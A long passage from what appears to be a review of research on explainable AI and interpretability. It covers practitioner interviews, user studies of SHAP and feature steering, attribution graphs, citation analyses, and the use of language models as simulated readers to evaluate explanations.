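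Later interviews also suggest that practitioners often want explanations for other people's benefit. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language-processing models, ten in industry and five at universities. Thirteen gave reasons the researchers classed as justification, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations, and five gave reasons classed as control, mostly debugging. One data scientist at a consultancy said that explanations reassure clients such as doctors, who are afraid to adopt a model without them.

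A practitioner who wants to reassure a client has less incentive to look for an explanation that exposes a fault, and a convincing but false explanation might reassure the client just as well. The specialists didn't endorse this, and said that a useful explanation has to reflect what the model does and be easy to understand. But participants in the two fault-finding studies by Adebayo and colleagues had to judge whether a model was good enough rather than present it to a client.

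The specialists reported that an explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to a client or project partner. They could also lack the knowledge to interpret an explanation themselves, as when a language engineer tries to make sense of a model's decisions about medical texts. The engineer, who knows what the scores mean, may need to read the explanation with a doctor, who knows whether the highlighted symptoms are relevant.

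### Low satisfaction and conflicting methods

Eleven of the 15 specialists said the explanation methods they used were insufficient for their goals. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, and the answers mainly concern feature attributions rather than newer tools such as SAEs.

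Some of the difficulties the specialists described were practical, so the 73 per cent doesn't measure how many people misunderstood an explanation. The methods were slow, used a lot of memory, depended on poorly maintained software, or could not cope with large language models. Even if the 15 were a random sample of specialists, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 48 to 89 per cent. They were not a random sample. The researchers contacted 94 people, of whom 14 were interested, and found one more through a referral. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, while people who had given up on explanations were less likely to be on the list.

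*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) offers some support from a different group, 18 participants who worked with text at one large technology company. They reported nearly identical challenges with interpretability, although their tasks varied. The difficulties don't seem specific to one kind of task, but they might reflect that company's tools and habits.

Some of the specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used several methods on the same model, partly to compare their explanations, and found the comparison hard. When two methods explain the same prediction differently, researchers call it the disagreement problem. The conditional and interventional versions of Shapley values can disagree in this way, and a practitioner who sees both has to work out which one suits their question.

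The specialists said they had no accepted benchmark for comparing explanation methods. Some suggested adding human-written reasons to datasets, so that practitioners could check each method's explanations against them. This would make comparisons easier, but it would favor the method that agrees most with people. If a model detects fake hotel reviews by the word "Chicago", an explanation that correctly highlights that word would score lower than one that highlights words a person would have chosen. A better comparison would start from the practitioner's question. For example, a practitioner who wants to know whether changing a word changes the output can change it and run the model again.

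### How data scientists decide that they have seen enough

A similar conflict arises when a chart contradicts its reader's expectations. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants received a notebook with the data, the model, a SHAP tutorial and SHAP charts, and could also write their own code. They thought aloud as they worked, answered ten multiple-choice questions, and then discussed what they had relied on.

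The researchers classed 12 participants as experts and 11 as novices, mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. All were aged 21 to 30, so none of the experts had decades of practice.

Experts began by asking what the data was for and forming hypotheses about it, then used SHAP as one of several ways to check those hypotheses. They typically read the tutorial, studied one representative chart and skimmed the others. Once they felt they understood enough, many stopped consulting the charts and relied on intuition shaped by their first impressions.

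Novices began with SHAP. They studied the charts closely and went back to them before answering questions, but they did not use other methods to check them against the data. They also readily made up reasons for the patterns they saw. One said that passengers with expensive tickets survived more often because they were in a safer part of the ship and had more boats. Similarly, a participant in the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues thought widowed people earned more because they had inherited assets. Such explanations may be true, but being able to think of one is not evidence that the chart is right.

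Two of the novices formed opposite beliefs about the same model. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and judged that an individual prediction fitted this pattern. The other concluded from a chart that women were more likely to survive, as they were in reality. Both had the same notebook, so at least one of them had misread or misremembered it. The first novice checked the prediction only against a memory of another SHAP chart, so the check could not correct the mistake.

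Experts made different mistakes. One could not tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope (the change in output per unit of the feature), which it is not. Several saw signs of bias in the charts, blamed SHAP when the cause was the data or the model, and used this as a reason to ignore the charts. Only two recognised that SHAP had revealed an existing problem. If the bank analyst reacted like the experts who blamed SHAP, she would see the high score for missing incomes, decide that the tool was unreliable, and leave the fault in place.

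Novices answered 80.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and experts 74.2 per cent. Naqvi and colleagues think novices did better because they read the charts more thoroughly. This is plausible, since the questions tested how well people could interpret explanations, but the gap is only 6.7 points, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 8 points in favour of the experts to 21 in favour of the novices. Both groups were about equally confident, with average ratings near 6 out of 7.

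The researchers suggest that mixed teams could combine the novices' openness with the experts' caution, but they did not test this. Hong and colleagues' interviews show that people at work have to negotiate whose view of the model prevails, which might make combining the two difficult.

### Good enough answers

Nobody can inspect every chart, so stopping early is often sensible. According to the theory of bounded rationality, people have limited time, information and attention, so they choose an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Economists and psychologists call this satisficing. It leads to mistakes when a wrong answer seems plausible enough to end the search.

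In an example from *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic survived, and a data scientist has to say what change would reverse the prediction. Raising the number of family members from three to five would reverse it, and so would lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10. Raising the age to 70 would not, because the passenger is in first class. But a data scientist who has seen in a chart that older passengers were generally less likely to survive might find the age change plausible and look no further.

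To test whether interpretability tools encourage satisficing, the researchers ran an experiment with 119 people who had experience of machine learning. Participants answered questions about a model of people's incomes and the data behind it, which contained two of the faults from the 2020 study: the altered ages and the duplicated education feature. There were five conditions:

- Control: an ordinary notebook without ready-made explanations.
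- Static charts: one group had charts of a GAM and another had SHAP charts.
- Interactive tools: one group used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and another used Google's What-if Tool. Both let users change a person's details and see how the prediction responds.

People with static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools did not help, although Kaur and colleagues had predicted that such tools would engage people for longer and lead to more accurate answers. People who used them still settled for inaccurate answers, reported more mental effort and rated their tools as less usable.

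The time difference is weak evidence of satisficing, because the control group had to find or write code for charts that the other groups were given. The accuracy difference is more informative. One explanation is that people learn about the data by working on it themselves. Another is that less capable or less motivated participants gave up more often in the control condition, which raised the average score of those who remained. Kaur and colleagues added hints to make that condition easier because they were worried about people dropping out.

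The researchers also looked for characteristics associated with accurate answers. Neither experience with machine learning nor a better understanding of the tool seemed to make people less likely to satisfice. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident, more sceptical, and less pleased with the tool's usability. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need a separate test. Scepticism alone is unlikely to be enough, since Naqvi and colleagues' experts were sceptical of SHAP and still missed what it revealed about the data.

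### Changing the model to test an explanation

People who can only look at an explanation have few ways to find out that they have misread it. When asked what they would like in a tool, several of Lincroft and colleagues' philosophy students in the PatchLens workshop described a way to test whether the model uses the information that the logit lens displays, which the lens alone could not show.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool of this kind and interviewed them as they used it. The model was CLIP, which matches pictures with text labels. An SAE split CLIP's representation of each picture into features. For every feature, the tool displayed a short description, example pictures that activate it strongly, and an attribution score:

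attribution = activation × rate of change of the label's score as the activation changes

Participants could then steer the model by changing a feature's strength and running the model again. They used a slider to set a number m between −1 and 1, and the tool multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + m. Setting m to −1 switched the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubled the activation. Seven of the eight participants had never steered a model before.

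Each session lasted about 40 minutes and had two tasks. In the first, text on a picture misled the model into, for example, labelling a banana as a zebra. In the second, replacing a man in a picture with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants began each task with only the scores, descriptions and example pictures. The researchers enabled the slider once participants had a hypothesis or were stuck.

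| | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

People could correct a prediction without understanding the error. One participant fixed the first problem on the fourth attempt without recognising that text was the cause or finding the feature responsible. Two participants strengthened features that belonged to the right answer, such as one for bananas. This can work whatever caused the error, so it doesn't reveal the cause.

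Seven participants switched off features they suspected of causing the error. This is a test of necessity, because if the error disappears, the model needed that feature to make the error on that picture. Labarta and colleagues note that their tool may have encouraged this strategy by ranking features according to how much they contributed to the wrong label.

### What made people trust a result

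Before they had the slider, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because the scores matched what they saw in the picture. With the slider, six based their trust on how the model responded when they changed a feature. One of the six had first praised the explanations for their consistency but later valued being able to verify a hypothesis. Three participants wanted more evidence before trusting the method, such as results on a whole test set.

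The model's response is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. But participants always used the slider last, when they had become more familiar with the tool and the task, so Labarta and colleagues can't attribute the change to steering alone.

The tasks were easy, too, because people could see the text or the woman in the picture. One participant asked for a task in which the cause was not obvious. Most participants guessed the cause correctly, and steering confirmed their guess. The study can't show whether steering would persuade someone to abandon a wrong guess, which is when a test is most valuable. Researchers could find out by including a feature that has a convincing description and a high score but no effect on the error, and recording how many people still blame it after switching it off.

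Participants differed in how much they concluded from their tests. One switched off a text feature, saw the right label appear and called this "a proof for the hypothesis". That is too strong if the hypothesis concerns pictures in general, because the participant had tested only one picture. Another called the relationship between the slider and the output a correlation. Labarta and colleagues count this as well-judged caution, but it understates the result. The participant had changed only the activation, so the intervention caused the change in the output.

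The slider alters an activation for one picture and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but only one participant understood this. Four thought that it adjusted the weights, and another thought that it fine-tuned the model. Changing the weights would affect every later picture, so someone with either misconception could believe that they had repaired the model when they had corrected only one output. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to use the model afterwards, so it is unclear whether the misconception would have led to a bad decision.

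When the interviewers asked about possible concerns, seven of the eight participants named at least one:

- Side effects: three worried that changing one feature could affect others. One suggested displaying a score for the effect on the whole model, so that users could decide whether a local correction was worth it.
- Excessive steering: two thought that large changes could make the model worse overall.
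- Generalisation: three said that correcting individual pictures does not show that the correction works on others.

People may also trust a finding because they trust whoever presents it. In the PatchLens workshop, some philosophy students declined to give an opinion on interpretability methods. Others attributed their trust in the logit lens to their conversations with the people running the workshop rather than to its output. A newcomer working alone would have no such conversations, and one with a persuasive colleague could come to trust a method for equally poor reasons.

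### Who takes part

Interviews with a few dozen people are better for discovering a problem than for estimating how common it is. Suppose one practitioner in ten confuses a SHAP value with a slope. If researchers interviewed 22 randomly chosen practitioners and everyone with this confusion revealed it, the chance of finding at least one case would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent. But if two of the 22 revealed it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all practitioners with the confusion would run from about 1 to 29 per cent.

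Participants in real studies are not chosen at random, so the samples are less informative than random ones would be. Hong and colleagues began with people they knew in industry and asked them to recommend others. They looked for people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to explain their models' results. This suits a study of how practitioners do this work, but would overstate how many of them do it.

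Recruiting strangers causes a different problem, because they may not have the expertise they appear to have. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on public forums and LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on their test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, they found that most participants knew much less than their scores had suggested and were using generative AI during the study. They discarded this round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted. Of the 290 people who responded this time, 108 qualified and 23 completed the study. The new participants were more likely to be genuine, but they may have been less varied than data scientists in general.

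Few of these interviews involved people who study the internals of language models. Researchers at Northeastern University have planned 15- to 30-minute interviews with interpretability researchers, and researchers from other fields, about their experiences and difficulties with methods that examine a model's internals (*Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research*, 2025). Three of the four investigators, including Lincroft, also worked on PatchLens, whose experiments were separate and involved newcomers. No results appear to have been published by October 2026, so the study is probably still under way.

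The sample may again be unusual. Northeastern University (2026) also invited students on an interpretability course to take part, describing the study there as an evaluation of what they learned. The course put doctoral students from other fields in teams with computer scientists and a mentor from an interpretability laboratory. These students could ask someone what a patching or probe result meant, so they may have avoided misunderstandings that a researcher learning the same methods alone would have.

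## How researchers learn to read findings and whether they use them

A data scientist who explains a model at work can usually open it and run tests. Interpretability researchers often have to understand someone else's finding about a model they have never used. They learn about it from a paper, an interactive article, a shared viewer or a course, and how much they learn depends partly on how much work the authors put into explaining it.

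### Research debt and the journal *Distill*

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, call this work interpretive labour. The author of a finding explains it once, but every reader pays the cost of understanding it. If the explanation takes a hours and each of N readers needs b hours, then:

total effort = a + bN

Suppose an author spends 10 hours on an explanation and 50 readers spend five hours each understanding it, for a total of 260 hours. If the author spent another 40 hours on diagrams and examples, and this cut the reading time to three hours each, the total would fall to 200 hours. The author might get no credit for the extra work, even though it would save readers 100 hours.

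Olah and Carter use the term research debt for the interpretive labour that authors leave undone. As a field grows, its members have more to read, so they specialise and understand less of each other's work. Their proposed remedy is distillation, which means reworking an idea until it is easy to understand. They consider this as hard as making a discovery, because it often requires new notation or a new way of thinking about the idea. They think few people do it because research communities don't treat it as a real contribution. Olah and Carter argue from experience and don't measure how long anyone spends reading.

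The online journal *Distill* tried to provide that recognition by publishing interactive articles on machine learning as scientific papers. Distill (2018) described its main service as legitimising non-traditional research and showing what was possible. By then it had reached more than a million readers and its papers averaged 23 citations each, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *Distill Update 2018* (2018).

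Popular, carefully presented formats weren't always the most informative for readers. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers for that year, including one on synthetic images called feature visualisations. In a later forced-choice task by Borowski and colleagues, ordinary photographs helped people more than these synthetic images did.

In July 2021 the editors of Distill suspended the journal for a year, with the option of extending the break indefinitely. Distill (2021) explains that the volunteers who ran it were burnt out. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, and they had to mentor authors whose work they might then reject. Critics also saw the editors' own articles as self-promotion.

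The editors had also lost faith in the idea behind the journal. They thought that institutions open to unusual formats would accept good articles anyway, and that publication in a journal would not persuade conservative ones. They concluded that the main obstacle was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that such articles required. If they were right, authors would need time and help as well as more credit for clear explanations.

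### Reading an attribution graph

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to interpret. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports on work by five organisations to replicate and extend this method. In one example, the small language model Gemma-2-2B continues the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph shows features for Texas activating first, followed by features that promote the answer "Austin". It also shows shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

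To get from a raw graph to an account like this, a reader has to do four things:

1. Select nodes. If 100 features are active on each token, a ten-token prompt has 1,000 of them. Software removes those with little influence on the output, but somebody has to decide how many to remove and which of the remaining paths to follow.
2. Read examples. For each remaining feature, the reader looks at passages that activate it and decides what they have in common.
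3. Group features. Several features may respond to Texas in slightly different ways, so the reader combines them into one "supernode" with a single label.
4. Test the account. The reader changes the value of a feature or group and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts.

The last step needs care because the shortcuts from Dallas to Austin may act as a backup. If they do, turning down the Texas features would leave "Austin" just as likely, even if the model normally relies on those features. A more informative test would replace the Texas features with California features and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

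Grouping features can depend on judgement even when their examples are clear. Models appear to find a word that rhymes with "bent" by using features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. A reader might conclude that the model combines several rough rules, or that it has a single rhyming mechanism that the method has split into pieces. Lindsey and colleagues say it is not yet clear which is correct.

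A reader also needs to know how much the graph leaves out. Error nodes represent activity in the model that the features fail to capture, and the replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output doesn't come from them:

replacement score = influence from input tokens / (influence from input tokens + influence from error nodes)

One of the substitute networks that Lindsey and colleagues trained for GPT-2 scored 0.723, so error nodes accounted for more than a quarter of the influence. The calculation adds the contribution of any feature pruned from the graph to the error nodes. The score therefore measures how much of the computation a reader gives up for a simpler diagram, but not whether the missing part would change the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues could not trace the important circuits at all in many of the graphs they examined, because error nodes were so common.

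Even a correct account covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds other pairs of numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. But graphs of addition show features that work like entries in a lookup table, because the method used to make the graphs doesn't preserve the geometry of the model's activations. Someone could follow all four steps carefully and still misunderstand how the model does addition in general.

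### Tools, tutorials and replication

Readers of a printed graph see only the nodes and groups its authors chose. A shared viewer lets them look at the examples behind a label and decide whether they would have chosen the same label. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs, along with a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Users can generate a graph from their own prompt, annotate and share it, and test a hypothesis by changing feature values.

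The release also included a notebook of worked examples and some graphs that the developers had not yet analysed, for others to try. Lindsey and colleagues provide a two-part video tutorial for beginners. Users do not need their own computing equipment to use the viewer, and they had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 report. Other tools try to simplify the display. ELIA, for example, adds plain-language descriptions to its circuit graphs.

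Replication is a stricter test than using a tool as intended. The research group EleutherAI wrote a separate library for attribution graphs, and the company Goodfire built its own version. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the replications reproduced many of the original findings and produced generally sensible graphs, though nobody could interpret some parts of them. This is good evidence that the method works outside the company that invented it, but it is not fully independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen were also leading authors on the original research. The replications also used much smaller models than the original study's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

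Goodfire's researchers used their version to study how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the year ended in a number close to 11, while others did so for any year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task. This account differed somewhat from an earlier one that other researchers reached with different methods. Goodfire's researchers noted that the narrow features probably resulted from how the method is trained, so the two accounts may differ because of the tools rather than because anyone misread the results.

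Nava Tintarev said in a talk that research on explanations more generally had few replications. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar about evaluation, summarises the talk.

### Would two readers reach the same account?

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the replication report gives a figure for how often two trained readers interpret a graph the same way, or how long they take. Lindsey and colleagues treat both as open problems. They ask whether researchers could make the grouping, tracing and testing more systematic, and suggest measuring the time from noticing a behaviour to finding a correct hypothesis about it. They also ask how well language models could interpret the graphs.

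An experimenter could measure agreement by having two readers separately choose which nodes of the same graph to keep. Suppose the graph has 200 nodes, each reader keeps 20, and 12 of these are the same. The readers agree on those 12 and on the 172 nodes that neither kept, or 92 per cent of all nodes. But two people who each picked 20 nodes at random would agree on 82 per cent, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.56.

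Readers who keep the same nodes may still interpret them differently. In the Dallas graph, one reader might think the answer depends mainly on the Texas features, while another might think the shortcuts are enough. The experimenter could ask both to predict what happens when the Texas features are turned off, then run the model that way to see who is right.

### Who builds on interpretability research

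Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied whether researchers in language processing use interpretability findings. They started with all papers from 2018 to 2023 at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and added the papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384 papers. Their category is broader than interpretability alone because it includes work on the limitations and robustness of models.

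In one comparison of subfields, a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, though the same was true of other subfields.

Other papers cited influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers from other subfields, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar.

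Some researchers did build on the findings. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from other subfields that, according to the same labels, were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed a new method. Interpretability work does sometimes lead to new methods, then, but this sample can't show how often, because it included only papers already labeled as strongly influenced.

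They also surveyed 138 people, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability:

| How interpretability research affects their work | Work on it | Don't work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes how they think about what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine people said that it did not affect their work. The results may overstate its influence because people interested in the subject were more likely to respond. The results are also weak evidence about industry, since only one respondent was a practitioner who did no research. A changed view of models is not necessarily a more accurate one, since a researcher who had misread the Colosseum patch could truthfully choose the second answer.

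People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, thought it had contributed less to progress than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this may be because these people know the average paper, while outsiders know mainly the famous ones. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding or a big picture. Olah and Carter had predicted this kind of fragmentation in fields that neglect research distillation.

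### How practitioners choose and check explanations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 cited rigorous research supporting the method.

Fifteen of the 34 people did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had difficulty explaining results to end users. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven people (15 + 26 − 34) found the methods helpful without knowing how to check an explanation.

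They may still have been right, because someone can use a chart to find a real fault and then confirm it by other means. But a person who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one is not well placed to judge how much it helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand, as Kaur and colleagues found. The sample is also small. If it were random, the 95 per cent interval for the share who could not check quality would be about 29 to 61 per cent.

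Moshkovitz and colleagues propose putting less effort into new methods and more into defining what explanations are for and testing whether they serve that purpose. To the objection that successful methods came before theory in deep learning, they reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress in rising accuracy, whereas explanation research has no comparable signal. They exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. This exemption is reasonable if the test is practical usefulness to an outside user, but other researchers still have to understand such findings correctly before they can build on them.

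### How few papers test explanations with people

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77 per cent proposed a new method, 56 per cent evaluated faithfulness, and 11 per cent included a user study.

The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. They didn't report accuracy separately for the question about user studies, which matters because rare things are easy to overcount. If the model misclassified one in ten papers without a user study as having one, the reported share would be about 10 per cent even if no paper had one.

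Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at a much lower figure. With a librarian's help, they searched the Scopus database in three steps:

1. They found 18,254 papers and preprints with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract.
2. They narrowed these to 253 that also had a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user test" in the title or abstract.
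3. They read the 253 papers, set aside 16 that were off topic, and found 128 that had tested an explanation method with people.

The headline figure is 0.7 per cent (128 of 18,254), but among the 237 relevant papers read, the share was 54 per cent.

The 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low, because it was calculated as if none of the papers excluded in the second step contained a human study. The search terms did not include "study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract said only "we ran a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched. If one in ten of the 18,001 excluded papers contained a human study, the true share would be about 11 per cent. The denominator also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, and Suh and colleagues accept that these may not need a test with users.

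They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. That allowance may be too small, since they also cite a survey of 300 papers from major AI conferences in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. The samples differ, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole field. But they all support the weaker conclusion that most papers on explanation methods don't test those methods with people.

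Human studies also don't always produce useful evidence. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three expert participants. In many, participants simply said whether something was explainable, or compared an explanation with an obviously worse one.

### What people want from an explanation

Researchers who do run a test have to decide what a good explanation should achieve. Timo Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in a preliminary review of 160 publications, according to a summary by Stumpf and colleagues. Many of these properties overlapped or were the same property under different names.

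In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers with experience of financial investment to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 properties are for different purposes. The table gives the combined averages for four properties and two purposes.

| The explanation should | Learning what a system can do | Auditing a system |
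|---|---|---|
| Be faithful to the system | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Be easy to understand | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| Cover everything the system uses | 3.45 | 4.28 |
| State its own limitations | 4.24 | 4.36 |

People wanted simplicity when getting to know a system and completeness when auditing it, which supports designing different explanations for different readers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly recommends in its checklist that researchers identify their audience, because developers and policymakers may need different language and levels of detail. But the ratings are opinions about imagined situations, so they don't show that an auditor would understand a complete explanation better than a short one, or would notice a stated limitation.

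### Why usage figures are weak evidence of understanding

Researchers can easily count citations, graphs and course completions, but people can cite a paper, generate a graph or finish a course without understanding a finding. Some may cite a paper after reading only its abstract, and citation counts include citations that misstate the result. A better measure would compare what the citing papers claim with what the original showed. For the Dallas graph, researchers could count how many citing papers mention the shortcuts, and how many present the result for one prompt as a general account of how models recall facts.

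The 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia show that people were interested and could operate the tool. The total doesn't show how many users made them, or whether anyone read the examples behind the labels or tested an explanation with an intervention. In the PatchLens study, people who wrote many more prompts of their own did not score higher on the knowledge test. Records of interventions would be more informative than a count of graphs, especially if users had to write down a prediction before each intervention.

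People who finish a course may have known much of the material beforehand, and those who struggled may have dropped out. Stumpf and colleagues recommend comparing how well people think they understand with how well they actually understand. Speith distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the output or the model. A course could test understanding by giving students an unfamiliar attribution graph at the start and another at the end. For each graph, students would explain it, predict the effect of switching off a group of features, and rate their confidence. The test would also need two controls that the chess experiment lacked: a comparison group, and the opposite graph order for half the students.

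## Tests with language models in place of human readers

Many researchers test explanations on a language model instead of on students, because somebody has to recruit students and mark their answers, and each student can see an attribution graph for the first time only once. Using a language model also costs far less. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7 in *ConSim*, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of one image network with people would cost about $25,000. A language model can also retake a test with no memory of the first attempt. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

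Researchers run these tests for two purposes. Some want to estimate what a person would understand, so the language model's score is useful only if people would score similarly. Others want to know whether an explanation helps a language model do a job, because researchers now use investigator agents, which are language models with tools for examining other models. In that case the language model is the intended reader, so its score matters even if people would score differently.

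### Scoring neuron labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored short descriptions of neurons in three steps:

1. A language model reads passages along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a label.
2. A language model receives the label and some passages without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
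3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A label can be too broad and still score well. Suppose a neuron's activations on the four words "The storm hit Paris" are 0, 9, 1 and 0, and the predictions from the label "storms and the damage they cause" are 0, 8, 6 and 0. The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 0.80, even though the neuron hardly responds to "hit", the word that describes damage.

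The score also depends on the choice of passages. A label about the meaning of songs would probably score well for BERT's neuron 221 on questions from Quora but badly on text from Wikipedia. Because a language model makes the predictions, the score shows whether a language model can use the label, which is only indirect evidence of whether people can.

### The three phases of ConSim

ConSim applies forward simulation to explanations of text classifiers. The explanations consist of concepts, which are directions in the classifier's activations. Readers usually see a concept as the five words that activate it most strongly. A language model, called the simulator, takes the participant's place:

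1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it reads 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some conditions, the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without any explanations.

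Some conditions skip the learning phase. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts.

Poché and colleagues used ConSim to rank methods of finding concepts, with GPT-4o-mini as the main simulator. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation by adding up positive parts, came first. SAEs and independent component analysis shared second place. Two other methods ranked below a condition with no explanation. The ranking is based on how often one method beats another in matched settings, so it doesn't show how large the differences are.

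Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, so the ranking doesn't depend on one simulator, but all three models could share tendencies that people don't have. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation between language models and people, but acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking. They see the method as an approximation that can help researchers decide which human studies are worth paying for.

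When the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was given real class names such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference to its score. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself, without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped in other conditions, where they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

Some researchers train a substitute reader instead of prompting one. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, trained networks to imitate a classifier, some with explanations in the input and some without. They used the difference in performance to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. But a trained network may use patterns in the explanations that no person would notice. The networks also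 saw explanations of the test inputs. Sun and colleagues consider this safe because highlights add no new information to the text, but the choice of highlighted words can still reveal the classifier's prediction.

### How simulators bypass explanations

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined the shortcut more closely. Two of its nine authors had also worked on ConSim. The paper used four simulators, each with at most 15 billion parameters, and six datasets to test three kinds of explanation: concepts from an SAE, word scores from LIME, and reasons written by a language model. In one control, the simulator saw only the task description and the class names. In the other, it also saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions.

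Three of the simulators averaged between about 64 and 68 per cent, with or without explanations. Concepts generally raised scores by one to three percentage points over the matching control. Word scores produced a significant gain for only one of these three simulators, and written reasons for none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation than with examples alone.

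The control with only class names scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent, because the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. To reach 70 per cent, a simulator must match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, even if it matches all of its correct answers (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The simulator had no information about the classifier beyond the class names, so the same texts were presumably hard for both. A high score can therefore reflect similar mistakes rather than anything learned from an explanation.

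The shortcut was clearest with film reviews, where the simulators labelled the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the class names, every simulator labelled more than 90 per cent of the reviews correctly. But whatever information they were given, the simulators matched the classifier's output only 45 to 53 per cent of the time.

Across all datasets, a simulator gave the same answer under any two conditions 77 to 90 per cent of the time on average. The changes in the other answers largely cancelled out, because about as many became right as became wrong. For example, if 15 of 100 answers change in a two-class task and the score rises by one point, eight have become right and seven wrong.

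Very different explanations could lead to the same score. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, the SAE's main concept for dentists included "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another method's concept included "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and counted against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2 per cent. Instructing the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when its own answer differed didn't solve the problem, and generally lowered the scores.

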